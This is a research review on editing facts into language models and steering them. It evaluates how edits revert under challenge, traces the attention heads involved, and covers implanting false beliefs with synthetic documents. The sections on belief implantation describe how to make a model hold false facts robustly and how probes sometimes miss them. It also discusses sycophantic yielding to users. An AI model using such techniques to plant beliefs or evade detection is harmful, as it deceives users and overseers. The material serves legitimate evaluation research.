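On one benchmark of long factual texts, editing Llama-3-8B with MEMIT raised the word overlap between its answers and the target only from 23.7 to 30.5 per cent, while AnyEdit raised it to 93.0 per cent. The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. AnyEdit feeds the model correct text while making the edit, as in teacher forcing, but the model generated the scored answers freely.

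The same results weaken the claim that editing at one token cannot work on long texts. UnKE, which Jiang and colleagues also count as a single-token method, reached 93.3 per cent without chunks, and adding chunks raised its score to 99.7 per cent. UnKE retrains a whole layer, whereas the standard version of AnyEdit changes one MLP. How much of the model a method can change therefore seems to matter, as well as how many tokens it acts at, though UnKE also deteriorated on the longest targets.

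AnyEdit depends on the wording of the question. On another benchmark, the overlap fell from 95.9 to 46.5 per cent when the researchers rephrased the question. Part of the edit may work only while the model reproduces the text in the expected order. A follow-up, *AnyEdit++* (2026), adapts the chunk boundaries to the text and reports higher average similarity, but similarity measures only how well the model recites the new text. A model that recites an edited biography perfectly might still give the old birthplace when asked to compare two writers.

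### Judging the whole chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the old fact can return at many points along the way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CRANE*, using models that take images as well as text. In one example, the image shows the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, and the model is edited to identify it as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the new answer almost perfectly. When it writes freely, it identifies the library from the image in its reasoning, rejects the edited fact and returns to the original answer.

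Teacher forcing never produces that reasoning, so Huang and colleagues let the models write freely and used four measures. A simple program computes the first, and a judge model that reads the chain as well as the answer scores the other three:

- Schema integrity is the share of outputs with a valid reasoning block followed by an answer.
- Grounded success requires the edited answer and reasoning that explicitly relies on the edited fact.
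- Edit independence requires that the edit leave no trace in the reasoning or answer to an unrelated question.
- Intermediate entity used records whether the model uses the edited fact as a step towards a further answer.

One of the three reported failure modes is structural collapse, in which the edited model loses the ability to write in its trained format. In the reasoning model Vision-R1, fine-tuning, a LoRA edit and WISE each reduced schema integrity to zero. After WISE, 68 per cent of the outputs were repetitive or garbled.

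Cognitive dissonance means that the reasoning mentions the edited fact but follows the image instead. With IKE on Vision-R1, grounded success was 57.2 per cent when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8 per cent when the image contradicted it. IKE puts the edited fact in the prompt, so the model is rejecting information in its own context. Rejection might be rarer or more common when the fact is edited in the weights, where the conflict between the old and new versions may be less explicit.

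In the third failure, shallow internalization, an edit's success depends on the exact wording of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE achieved 91.2 per cent grounded success with the original question but 0.2 per cent with a rephrased one.

For GRACE on Vision-R1, grounded success was 0.0 per cent when the image contradicted the edit and the researchers rephrased the question or used a different photograph. Conventional accuracy with teacher forcing was close to 100 per cent. The zero is probably weak evidence about the reasoning, because a new photograph misses GRACE's lookup table and the model answers as if nobody had edited it. The UNAM example also scores zero, but there the edited fact reaches the reasoning and the model rejects it, a difference that is visible only in the chain of reasoning.

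The judge may also be less strict than the definition of grounded success. It gave fine-tuned Vision-R1 68.7 per cent grounded success on compatible images, although none of the model's outputs had a valid reasoning format. It must have accepted reasoning outside the required format or credited answers that had no reasoning. The definition itself can be too strict, because a model that has completely absorbed the new fact might answer correctly without mentioning it in the reasoning, and would score zero.

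Huang and colleagues' method, also called CRANE, retrieves edited facts and trains the model to follow them even when the image contradicts them. On multi-step questions with contradictory images, the model used the edited fact in 96.9 per cent of chains, but its accuracy was only 40.8 per cent. An edited fact can therefore persist through the reasoning even when the conclusion is wrong.

The conflict with an image has no direct equivalent in text. The closest text-only work from 2026 is Fu, Bai and colleagues' *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, which also trains models to reason over retrieved facts. Its main measures cover edit success, paraphrases and effects on other facts. The training rewards correct answers and a reasoning format with words such as "step", but neither reward checks whether the steps are consistent with the edit.

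*ACE* (2025) looks for intermediate steps in the activations of text models, before the model writes anything. When it disables the last part of an edit, the intermediate steps remain but the model no longer answers correctly. The paper concludes that the new fact passes through those steps. But disabling the last part would have the same result if the edit had only inserted the new answer at the end. A better test would be to disable an intermediate step and check whether the answer changes.

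### One contradiction under several scoring methods

Suppose a researcher has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome and asks the edited model where it is. The model writes this invented answer:

> The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Gustave Eiffel's company designed it. It opened in 1889. It is made of iron. It stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris.

The first sentence states the edited fact. The fifth contradicts it through a related fact that nobody edited, the location of the park. The grade depends on how much of the answer the scoring method reads and what it compares it with:

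| Scoring method | What it takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The prediction of "Rome" after the prompt | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, natural stop | Text up to the first full stop | Correct |
| *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* | The first 50 tokens | Fail, because "Paris" appears |
| ROUGE-L against a text ending "in Rome" | All five sentences | About 97% |
| Rosati and colleagues, claim classifier | All five sentences | Contradicts the edit |
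| Huang and colleagues, grounded success | The reasoning and a final answer | Zero if the final answer is Paris |

Yang and colleagues treat a full stop as a natural end to an answer, so even their more realistic test would miss the fifth sentence. The 50-token rule covers it only because the sentences are short. If these sentences were a chain of reasoning and the final answer were Rome, the grounded-success judge would have to decide whether the first sentence counts for more than the fifth.

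The claim classifier, a second automatic measure from LEME, labels a passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or neither. Human annotators agreed much better on this task than on the ratings, at about 0.65. Under their guidelines, even a slight contradiction counts, so the passage contradicts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its last sentence and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in its first. A passage that placed the tower in London would get the same two labels.

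Running the classifier on each sentence separately would solve this. The first sentence supports Rome, the next three are neutral and the fifth supports Paris. With enough answers from the edited and unedited models, these labels would show where in the text the old fact tends to return, even before a user challenges the answer. As with the Métro station in the earlier example, the park's old location doesn't show that the edit has stopped working. To check, the researcher would cut the text just before the fifth sentence, replace the first sentence with a neutral one so that the model can't copy "Rome" from it, and ask for the tower's city.

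## Edited facts in conversation and under challenge

When an edited model writes a passage by itself, only its own text can bring the old fact back. In a conversation, a user can also bring it back by asking about related facts, mentioning the old answer or insisting that the new one is wrong.

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small 2023 model that is far weaker than current ones. They used MEMIT to change one fact at a time and studied 50 successful edits. GPT-4 then played a user who talked to the edited model for up to five turns, and human annotators read the conversations.

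In 19 conversations (38 per cent), the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and went back to the old one. In another 11 (22 per cent), it denied the new answer and settled on neither. With so few conversations, the underlying rate of reversion could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 52 per cent.

One edit changed the author of *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly said he is a biologist. It then contradicted its earlier statement about the novel and reverted to the original answer. The edit had not changed Dawkins's profession, which presumably fitted badly with writing a horror novel. An edit can therefore conflict with unedited facts about the new answer (Dawkins) as well as about the subject (the novel).

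Ma and colleagues told GPT-4, which played the user, to look for confusion, ask questions that would draw the edited model into a conflict, and finish by asking the model to choose between the two answers. In the example they gave GPT-4, an edit has changed Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player, and one suggested question is about "the king of basketball". Some of GPT-4's questions therefore probably reintroduced the old answer, and an ordinary user might cause fewer reversions.

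The annotators also found invented claims in 78 per cent of the conversations, including one that the United Kingdom borders China. A model of this size produces invented claims even without edits, so this figure is hard to interpret without the unedited model's rate.

### A single expression of doubt

Ma and colleagues also challenged edited facts directly in two ways, using 2,000 edits from the CounterFact benchmark. In one challenge, the user insists that the answer must be something else and asks for the correct one. In the other, the user asserts the old answer, and the prompt also includes most of the model's reply, with an apology and an admission that the user is right, so the model only has to complete the last sentence.

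The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-chat. KN changes individual neurons, and SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a separate small model. The other methods also appeared in the long-form tests.

| Method | New answer, plain question | New answer after doubt | Old answer after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 2.3% | 0.8% | 49.1% |
| MEND | 55.6% | 9.8% | 30.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 16.9% | 40.7% |
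| MEMIT | 99.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 9.0% | 40.8% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 1.3% | 49.3% |

IKE, the prompt-based method, lost almost all of its edits when the answer was doubted, although it had been the most robust method when Ma and colleagues reworded the question or surrounded it with other text. ROME and MEMIT kept more of their edits. They kept even more in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, which stuck to the new answer in 44.8 per cent of cases with ROME and 58.7 per cent with MEMIT.

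The last column counts how often a model gave the old answer, whether or not the edit had taken effect, so it is not a rate of reversion. KN edits hardly ever took effect, which left a KN-edited model almost nothing to revert from, yet it gave the old answer 49.1 per cent of the time. KN is therefore an accidental control that shows roughly what an unedited model writes after these challenges. If the row averages the two challenges, we would expect a figure near 50 per cent when the prompt with the ready-made apology nearly always produces the old answer and the other prompt hardly ever does.

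After ROME, at least 42 per cent of the answers contained neither fact. Many of these were probably attempts to comply, because a user who says the answer is something else is asking for a different one. A model that complied in this way would change its answers about true facts just as often.

Expressing doubt about an edited fact doesn't appear to remove the edit. In a trial on 1,000 edits made with ROME, Ma and colleagues added a step that extracts the factual question from the surrounding text before the model answers it. The model then kept the new answer in 75.5 per cent of cases where doubt was expressed, up from 16.9 per cent. The changed weights could still produce the new answer when the model received the question without the surrounding text.

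### Ten challenges in a row

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) challenged edited models for up to ten turns, as a user who keeps disagreeing might. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, replaces false answers with true ones, whereas editing tests usually do the opposite. For each of three models, they collected questions the model answered wrongly, sampled about 2,000 of them, and used seven editing methods to insert the right answers.

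In a test by Huang, Chen and colleagues, the user tells the edited model that its answer is wrong. They record the share of replies at each turn in which the model says "Yes", meaning that it stands by the corrected fact. In-context editing, a simpler version of IKE, was one of the two best methods at producing the right answer initially, but it did poorly compared with the other methods once the user objected.

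This matches what happened to IKE, although here the facts in the prompt were true, so their fragility can't be due to the model recognising a falsehood planted by a researcher. In both experiments, the model's weights still favour the old answer, and the new fact in the prompt competes with a more recent message from the user.

A model that tends to answer "Yes" to any question could score well on a count of "Yes" replies at the tenth turn without retaining the edited fact. Asking the unedited model the same questions would show how strong this tendency is.

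### When the prompt mentions the old answer

An edited model can revert to the old fact without being challenged if the prompt brings that fact up. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as President of the United States. The edited model completed a sentence about who is President with Trump, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same sentence, it answered Biden.

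They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt and the old answer to the same prompt with such a prefix. They used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. These are the shares of prompts on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
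|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.7% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the model had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these rates don't show how often edits in general are superficial. In each case at least one of those three methods fails, so their average rate must be at least 33.3 per cent. In the last column it is 36.4 per cent, barely above that minimum.

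The prompts were selected without using AlphaEdit, so its row is more informative. Its edits reverted on 72.5 per cent of the Wikipedia prompts on which some other method had failed. The same facts tend to be vulnerable with any of these methods, which suggests that the cause is partly the fact or the prompt.

### Which attention heads carry the old answer

To find where the reversion happens, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model twice, once on the plain prompt and once with the prefix. They then copied a single vector from the prefixed run into the plain run, one layer at a time at each of two positions, and checked whether the answer changed.

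One position is the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. In the later layers, copying the vector at this position into the plain prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, even though that prompt had no prefix. By that depth, the vector already leads the model to the old answer.

The other position is the last token of the subject, such as "States" in "United States". Copying this vector had an effect in the earlier layers, mainly by making the new answer less likely. Between about layers 5 and 15, the new answer built up more weakly at this position when the prefix was present, but the old answer never overtook it there. So the prefix weakens the new fact in the earlier layers, and the old answer reaches the last position later by another route.

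The old answer probably returns through attention. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from inside the network to show which words that vector makes probable. The MLPs tended to make the old answer less probable, while a few late attention layers, including layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, made it much more probable. When they zeroed the output of these attention layers in the prefixed run and repeated the copying, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

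Within these layers, a small number of heads wrote the old answer into the last position. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, they included head 20 in layer 27 and heads 6 and 7 in layer 31. The researchers zeroed every head whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 and ran the prefixed prompts again:

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before and after | New answer, before and after |
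|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

This ablation is the best evidence that the heads help cause the reversion. They are only part of the cause, because the old answer remained more probable than the new one in every row. Removing the heads mostly weakened the old answer without restoring the edit. In the first row, the old answer lost 21.6 points and the new one gained 4.2, so about 17 points went to other words. Other heads may also have compensated for the removed ones, which would explain some of the old answer's remaining probability.

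Xie and colleagues then looked inside the heads. A head's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, which they obtained by decomposing its output matrix:

z = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

The directions u stay the same for every prompt, and the prompt determines the weights λ. The researchers ranked the directions by how much removing each one lowered the old answer's probability. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, removing the top 5 per cent of directions in the identified heads lowered the old answer from 61.4 to 52.8 per cent, and removing the top 10 per cent lowered it to 48.6. In head 6 of layer 31, the top 5 per cent decoded to the old answer in 63 per cent of cases and to the new one in 2 per cent. That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose those directions for favouring the old answer.

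### Remembering the old fact or copying it

The heads might be retrieving the old fact from the model's weights, or copying a name from the prefix. All three prefixes point to the old answer, and one contains only that answer. Copying also fits the finding that the old answer doesn't build up at the subject token, "United States", where a model normally gathers stored information about a subject.

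A prefix with a third name would separate the two explanations. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the edited model answer Merkel as often as the original question made it answer Biden, the model would be repeating the name in the prompt, and the reversion would be little evidence of which facts it retains.

The old answer can also return when the model cannot copy it from the prompt. Ma and colleagues put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before the question, with the old answer removed. After an edit with ROME, the old answer appeared in 26.3 per cent of outputs, compared with 2.2 per cent for an equivalent prompt with no passage. With MEMIT, adding the passage raised the rate from 2.0 to 14.5 per cent. The old answer must have come from the model itself or from clues in the passage.

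Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to forget certain facts. Token strings optimised to elicit a forgotten answer made some late attention heads write it again. Removing the top 10 per cent of directions in those heads cut the answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. The strings need not contain the answer, so this is better evidence of retrieval than the repeated name is, but it comes from only 50 examples.

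### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

So far, each edit has replaced one short answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted whole stories and asked whether the model treats them as it treats things it learned in ordinary training. They call this belief depth and measure it by three criteria:

- Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly depend on it.
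- Robustness means that the fact survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenge.
- The model's internal representation of the fact should resemble its representation of true statements.

They tested 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, implanting one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league in 2022, to claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact, they wrote a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it is true.

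They compared three methods. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. For mechanistic editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited these into the weights with AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic-document fine-tuning, trains the model on about 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The invented documents are roughly 500 tokens each, which comes to about 20 million tokens per fact.

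In the self-scrutiny robustness test, the model is told that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, the model has to find what is false in a text consistent with the implanted fact. In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spends four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the model that the implanted fact is false. A judge model classifies each answer by whether it better fits the implanted fact or the true one.

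| Method | Use in related tasks | Under scrutiny and challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly successful | Large drop; often abandoned in debate |
| Mechanistic editing | Mostly failed | Failed |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly successful | Small drop, except for the least plausible facts |

Models trained on synthetic documents often argued back in the debate, citing invented details from the documents as evidence. One reason this method works better than AlphaEdit may be that the documents supply a network of supporting claims, while AlphaEdit has to insert the story one sentence at a time. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help, so the number of edits alone doesn't explain the gap.

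The self-scrutiny test puts prompting at a disadvantage. A prompted model has the false fact in its instructions, and the new instruction tells it to ignore what it was taught, so it may abandon the fact simply because it is following that instruction. The debate is a fairer comparison, because the opponent has to persuade the model.

Slocum and colleagues also discard answers that the judge finds ambiguous, which can make a fact look more robust if challenges leave the model undecided. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4 as the user, 20 of the 50 conversations (40 per cent) contained neither a reversion nor a refusal to settle on an answer. Leaving out the 11 undecided conversations would raise this to 20 out of 39, or 51 per cent.

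### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

Training on synthetic documents was least effective for false facts like the inverse cube law. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This inconsistency did not depend on a long conversation.

In two studies, facts that the model knew better were harder to replace. Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible each false fact was before training, using the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this plausibility accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation between facts in how well the model learned them. Ma and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT edits to facts about frequently viewed Wikipedia subjects failed more often on reworded questions.

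Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false facts, two of them from the least plausible group, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The model switched from the false version to the true one in at most 10 per cent of its reasoning, and the same limit held for switches the other way. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with the implanted figure of 450°F. This differs sharply from the edited image models that rejected the new fact in their reasoning, though those models were also given an image that contradicted the edit.

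Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true. Yet the prompted models often stopped asserting the fact in debate, so a fact that a probe classifies as true may still not survive a challenge.

In a stricter test, researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it and trained new probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because a probe may pick up other traces of the training documents, such as their frequent use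 of words for surprise.

### Facts in a prompt that behave more like knowledge

To avoid training a new model for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. At test time, they put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as a failure if it cited the prompt as its source.

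On simple questions, success rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The push-back test was harder. The user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources contradict it, and the model passes only if it still asserts the fact at the end. The new model held its facts better than an ordinary prompted model but less well than models each trained on documents about a single fact. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

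Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers while the model answered. The original model showed a strong signal when its prompt contained a false fact. In the newly trained model, the signal was as low as it was for true facts, or lower, even though push-back could still make the model retract. The model may therefore retract for reasons other than a hidden judgement that the fact is false.

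### The comparison with an unedited fact

Models also abandon true facts when challenged, because of a tendency to agree with the user that researchers call sycophancy. A reversion under challenge is therefore evidence of a weak edit only if the model would have defended an ordinary fact better. The right comparison is an unedited fact that the model held with equal confidence beforehand and that faces the same challenge.

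Suppose, with invented figures, that a model abandons 60 per cent of its edited facts when challenged, and 40 per cent of unedited facts that it held equally firmly. The edit then accounts for 20 percentage points. Comparing the edited facts with very famous ones, of which the model abandons only 10 per cent, would overstate the edit's effect as 50 points.

It is easy to overestimate a model's confidence in an edited fact, because the editing method raises the probability of the new answer after one particular sentence. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ROME succeeded on 99.9 per cent of the original prompts but only 74.7 per cent of equivalent ones. To match the facts fairly, researchers should measure confidence over many rewordings of the question.

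The answer to which the model retreats matters as well. With the *Misery* edit in place, three versions of the challenge lead to different predictions:

| What the user says | If the model only yields to pressure | If the old fact is still in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins is wrong, with no other name | Various authors, or none | Mostly Stephen King |
| It was Stephen King | Yields as often as to a wrong name for an unedited novel | Yields more often |
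| It was Agatha Christie | Yields about as often as to King | Yields less often than to King, or corrects the user to King |

A challenge that names nobody is the most revealing, because the user can't have supplied King's name. Ma and colleagues used two challenges, one of them of this kind. Reporting its results separately from those of the prompt with the apology would show how often the old answer came back by itself.

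Existing comparisons with unedited facts are partial. Ma and colleagues show one conversation in which the unedited model keeps to the true author of *Misery* when the user doubts it. The stricter probe test in Slocum and colleagues includes true facts, some implanted in the same way as the false ones. Sutradhar and Roger compare their internal signal with the signal for true facts. Only the Ma example involves a challenge, and a single conversation cannot show how often an unedited model keeps to a true fact. Neither of the internal comparisons matches the facts by how confident the model is in them.

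Researchers should also test the unedited facts on the edited model, not the original. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single false fact made Qwen3-8B worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Such training may also change how readily a model accepts correction. If it makes the model resist correction on every fact, the model will defend its unedited facts more firmly too, and its success in a debate will be weaker evidence of how deeply it holds the implanted one.

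## How to design a test that can detect recovery

When a model abandons an edited fact after being challenged, a researcher learns little until she has also challenged it on an equally familiar unedited fact. Tests of steering and ablation need similar comparisons. By the twentieth turn of a conversation, a steered model may write like an unsteered one because the effect has faded, because the late questions gave the effect no chance to appear, or because the text has become incoherent. Distinguishing these cases takes extra runs, most of which the researcher has to plan before she starts.

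Suppose a researcher wants to know how long a steering vector for the sea keeps affecting a model's replies in a 20-turn conversation about looking after a fern. The steps below are in the order she needs them.

### Score every turn against a matched conversation

The experimenter first chooses the unit of scoring. In a conversation this is usually the reply, and in one long answer it might be a paragraph or a block of 100 tokens. A single label for the whole conversation can hide a return to normal behaviour. If a model is steered towards the sea and mentions it in the first 14 replies but not the last six, a judge who reads all 20 will probably still label the conversation as being about the sea. An average within one reply can mislead too. A reply that opens by describing a harbour, then stops and starts again without the sea, may get the same middling score as a reply that hints at the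 sea throughout, so the experimenter also records whether and where each reply restarts.

Next she runs the same conversation without the intervention. Otherwise, she may mistake the model's ordinary decline for a fading effect or for damage from the steering. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this decline can be in unmodified models, using more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. In one problem, the model has to work out when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. Some runs gave the model the whole problem at once, while in others a simulated user revealed one fact per turn.

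Average performance fell from about 90 per cent with the full problem to 65 per cent with the facts spread over turns, and it dropped even in two-turn conversations. These averages imply a relative loss of 28 per cent, but the paper's headline figure is 39 per cent, presumably because it averages the losses differently. The researchers also put the separate facts into one message as a list, which shows whether the rewording caused the loss.

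Most of the loss came from unreliability. The models' best attempts at a task got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. A researcher who runs each conversation once with steering and once without could therefore see a large difference by chance, so she should run both versions several times.

Her baseline has to come from the same model, questions and scores as the steered runs, so she can't just subtract 25 points from every late score. Laban and colleagues studied 2025 models and users who held back details the task required, and the decline may be smaller in other settings. In the 20-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the unsteered model scored the same at the beginning and the end, with all of its replies fluent and 2 per cent expressing the target concept.

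A third run, with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the judge receives the unsteered, steered and randomly steered answers to each prompt in shuffled order, labelled A, B and C. The labels don't reveal which answer was steered, so they can't bias the judge's scores in favour of steering. In a conversation, the experimenter should also hide the turn number, because it could bias the judge towards finding a decline in later turns.

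### Ask the late requests alone, and fix them in advance

Some questions leave less room for the sea than others. If turn 18 asks for the Latin names of five ferns, the score will drop whatever has happened to the vector. To avoid mistaking an awkward question for fading, she also asks it at the start of a fresh conversation, with and without steering. Let the effect be 70 points at turn 1 and take these invented scores for the question at turn 18:

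| | Asked alone | Asked at turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| With steering | 60 | 35 |
| Without steering | 5 | 5 |
| Effect | 55 | 30 |

The effect has dropped by 40 points since turn 1. The question accounts for 15 of those points, because the effect is only 55 when the same question opens a fresh conversation. The preceding turns account for the other 25.

She also writes all 20 questions before the first run. If another model plays the user and reacts to each reply, it may notice a stray mention of a harbour and ask about harbours, which would keep the sea in the conversation even without the vector. It could also object to the harbour and cause the model to return when it would not have done so unprompted. Fixed questions prevent the user's turns from sustaining or undoing the effect in only one condition.

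These two steps are hard to combine. The 20-turn test used a fixed sequence of follow-ups that referred back to earlier replies without naming their subject. Such follow-ups suit any topic, but a question like "How often should I water it?" makes no sense in a fresh conversation. "How often should I water a fern?" would work in both places. *DIAL* could compare its late turns with single requests because each of its ten requests made sense by itself. However, self-contained requests make the conversation less natural and give the model little reason to look back at what it wrote. If she needs questions that do refer back, she can put the context they need into a single message, as Laban and colleagues did with their list of facts.

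### Score fluency apart from the behaviour

Separate scores for the sea and for fluency stop her from confusing breakdown with fading. The 20-turn test shows how much a combined score can conceal. These are percentages of replies, averaged over the first three turns and the last three:

| Method | Expressed the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
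| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The last column falls for the system prompt because the concept faded while the text stayed fluent. It also falls for contrastive activation addition, but there it falls because the text broke down into loops, even though the concept appeared as often as before.

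The fluency judge in this test read one reply at a time, so it would pass a reply that copied the previous one almost word for word. The researcher should also measure how much each reply overlaps with earlier turns, as Herbster and colleagues did.

A simpler scheme, used in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), labels each answer "understeered", "successfully steered" or "oversteered". For a vector that adds emojis, a sentence with no emojis is understeered, a sentence with one or two is successfully steered, and a long string of emojis is oversteered. The labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on 600 answers, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the answer at every turn were labelled this way, a move from successfully steered to understeered would indicate fading or reversion, and a move to oversteered would indicate breakdown.

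### Stop the intervention at set points and branch

So far the steering vector has been on throughout. To learn what effect remains without it, the researcher continues the conversation twice from the end of turns 1, 5, 10 and 15, once with steering on and once with it off. The two branches share the same text up to the split, so any difference between them comes from the steering after that point. Without this comparison, she could mistake an effect that needs steering at every token for one that lasts after steering stops.

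The experimenter has to choose in advance when to stop steering. If she stops whenever the effect looks weak, some of those low scores will be due to chance, and the next reply will tend to score higher whether or not she stops. The effect would then appear to rebound when the steering stopped.

To help explain why an effect fades, the researcher can also branch in the other direction, taking the unsteered conversation at turn 10 and turning steering on for the first time. Suppose steering from the start gives an effect of 60 points at turn 1 and 30 at turn 10. If steering that begins at turn 10 also gives 30, the long context has weakened the vector's effect, and the earlier steering has done no further harm. If it gives 60, the fading comes from what the earlier steering left in the text or the cache.

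### Prefill and replay

A lasting effect can come from the text the steered model wrote or from the cache it built while steered. To separate the two, an experimenter can prefill the same text into the unsteered model, which builds a new cache, and compare the next reply with one generated from the old cache.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues included a version of this comparison in their 30-turn test of occupational roles. In one condition, the software kept the cache from earlier steered replies. They could not distinguish the role's rate of decline from that under ordinary steering in either model (p = 0.66 and 0.33). But new replies still received the vector in both conditions, so the old cache could only add to an existing effect. Repeating the comparison after steering stops would test the cache better.

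Prefill also shows whether a lasting effect is specific to steering. Laban and colleagues found that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation tend to rely on their earlier answers and not recover. A model that keeps writing about harbours after steering stops may be doing the same thing. A researcher can check by giving the unsteered model a passage about harbours written by a person. If it continues in the same way, the after-effect is an ordinary response to off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues used the same logic in the opposite case, showing that off-topic words alone can trigger a restart.

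Replay comes last because it needs finished texts. It can reveal an effect too weak to change the words the model chooses. Someone who scored only the text would mistake such an effect for complete recovery.

### Starting levels and first-turn settings

A method that starts low has little room to fall, which is probably why the steered role in Llama seemed to last better than the prompted one. In Qwen, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues combined the vector with the prompt, and the combination started higher than the prompt alone but declined faster (p = 0.006). On a scale from 0 to 3, the combination scored 2.62 over the first five turns and 2.21 over the last five, while the prompt alone went from 2.37 to 2.19. The combination did no worse than the prompt in either period, but a comparison of slopes alone would make it look less durable.

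The best remedy is to adjust the strength, using separate conversations, until both methods start at about the same level. Selecting only conversations that happen to start level would bias the comparison, because the weaker method's starting scores in them would be unusually high by chance and would tend to drop on the next turn even if its effect hadn't faded. If the starting levels can't be matched, the researcher should report the first and last scores as well as the slope.

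The method that works best on the first turn may also do badly later. *DIAL* compares its add-on network with an alternative that trains small additions to the model's weights and reads the concept from a line at the start of its first reply. On the first turn, the alternative expressed the concept slightly better, scoring 1.62 out of 2 against the add-on network's 1.55. On the second turn, the alternative scored 0.46 and the add-on network scored 1.13.

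The add-on network did much better when it was retrained with half of its requests placed after one to four turns of unrelated conversation. Its overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, while the score of the version trained on single requests had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth. Much of the decline in the original test therefore came from how the network was trained, so that decline may be weak evidence about steering in general.

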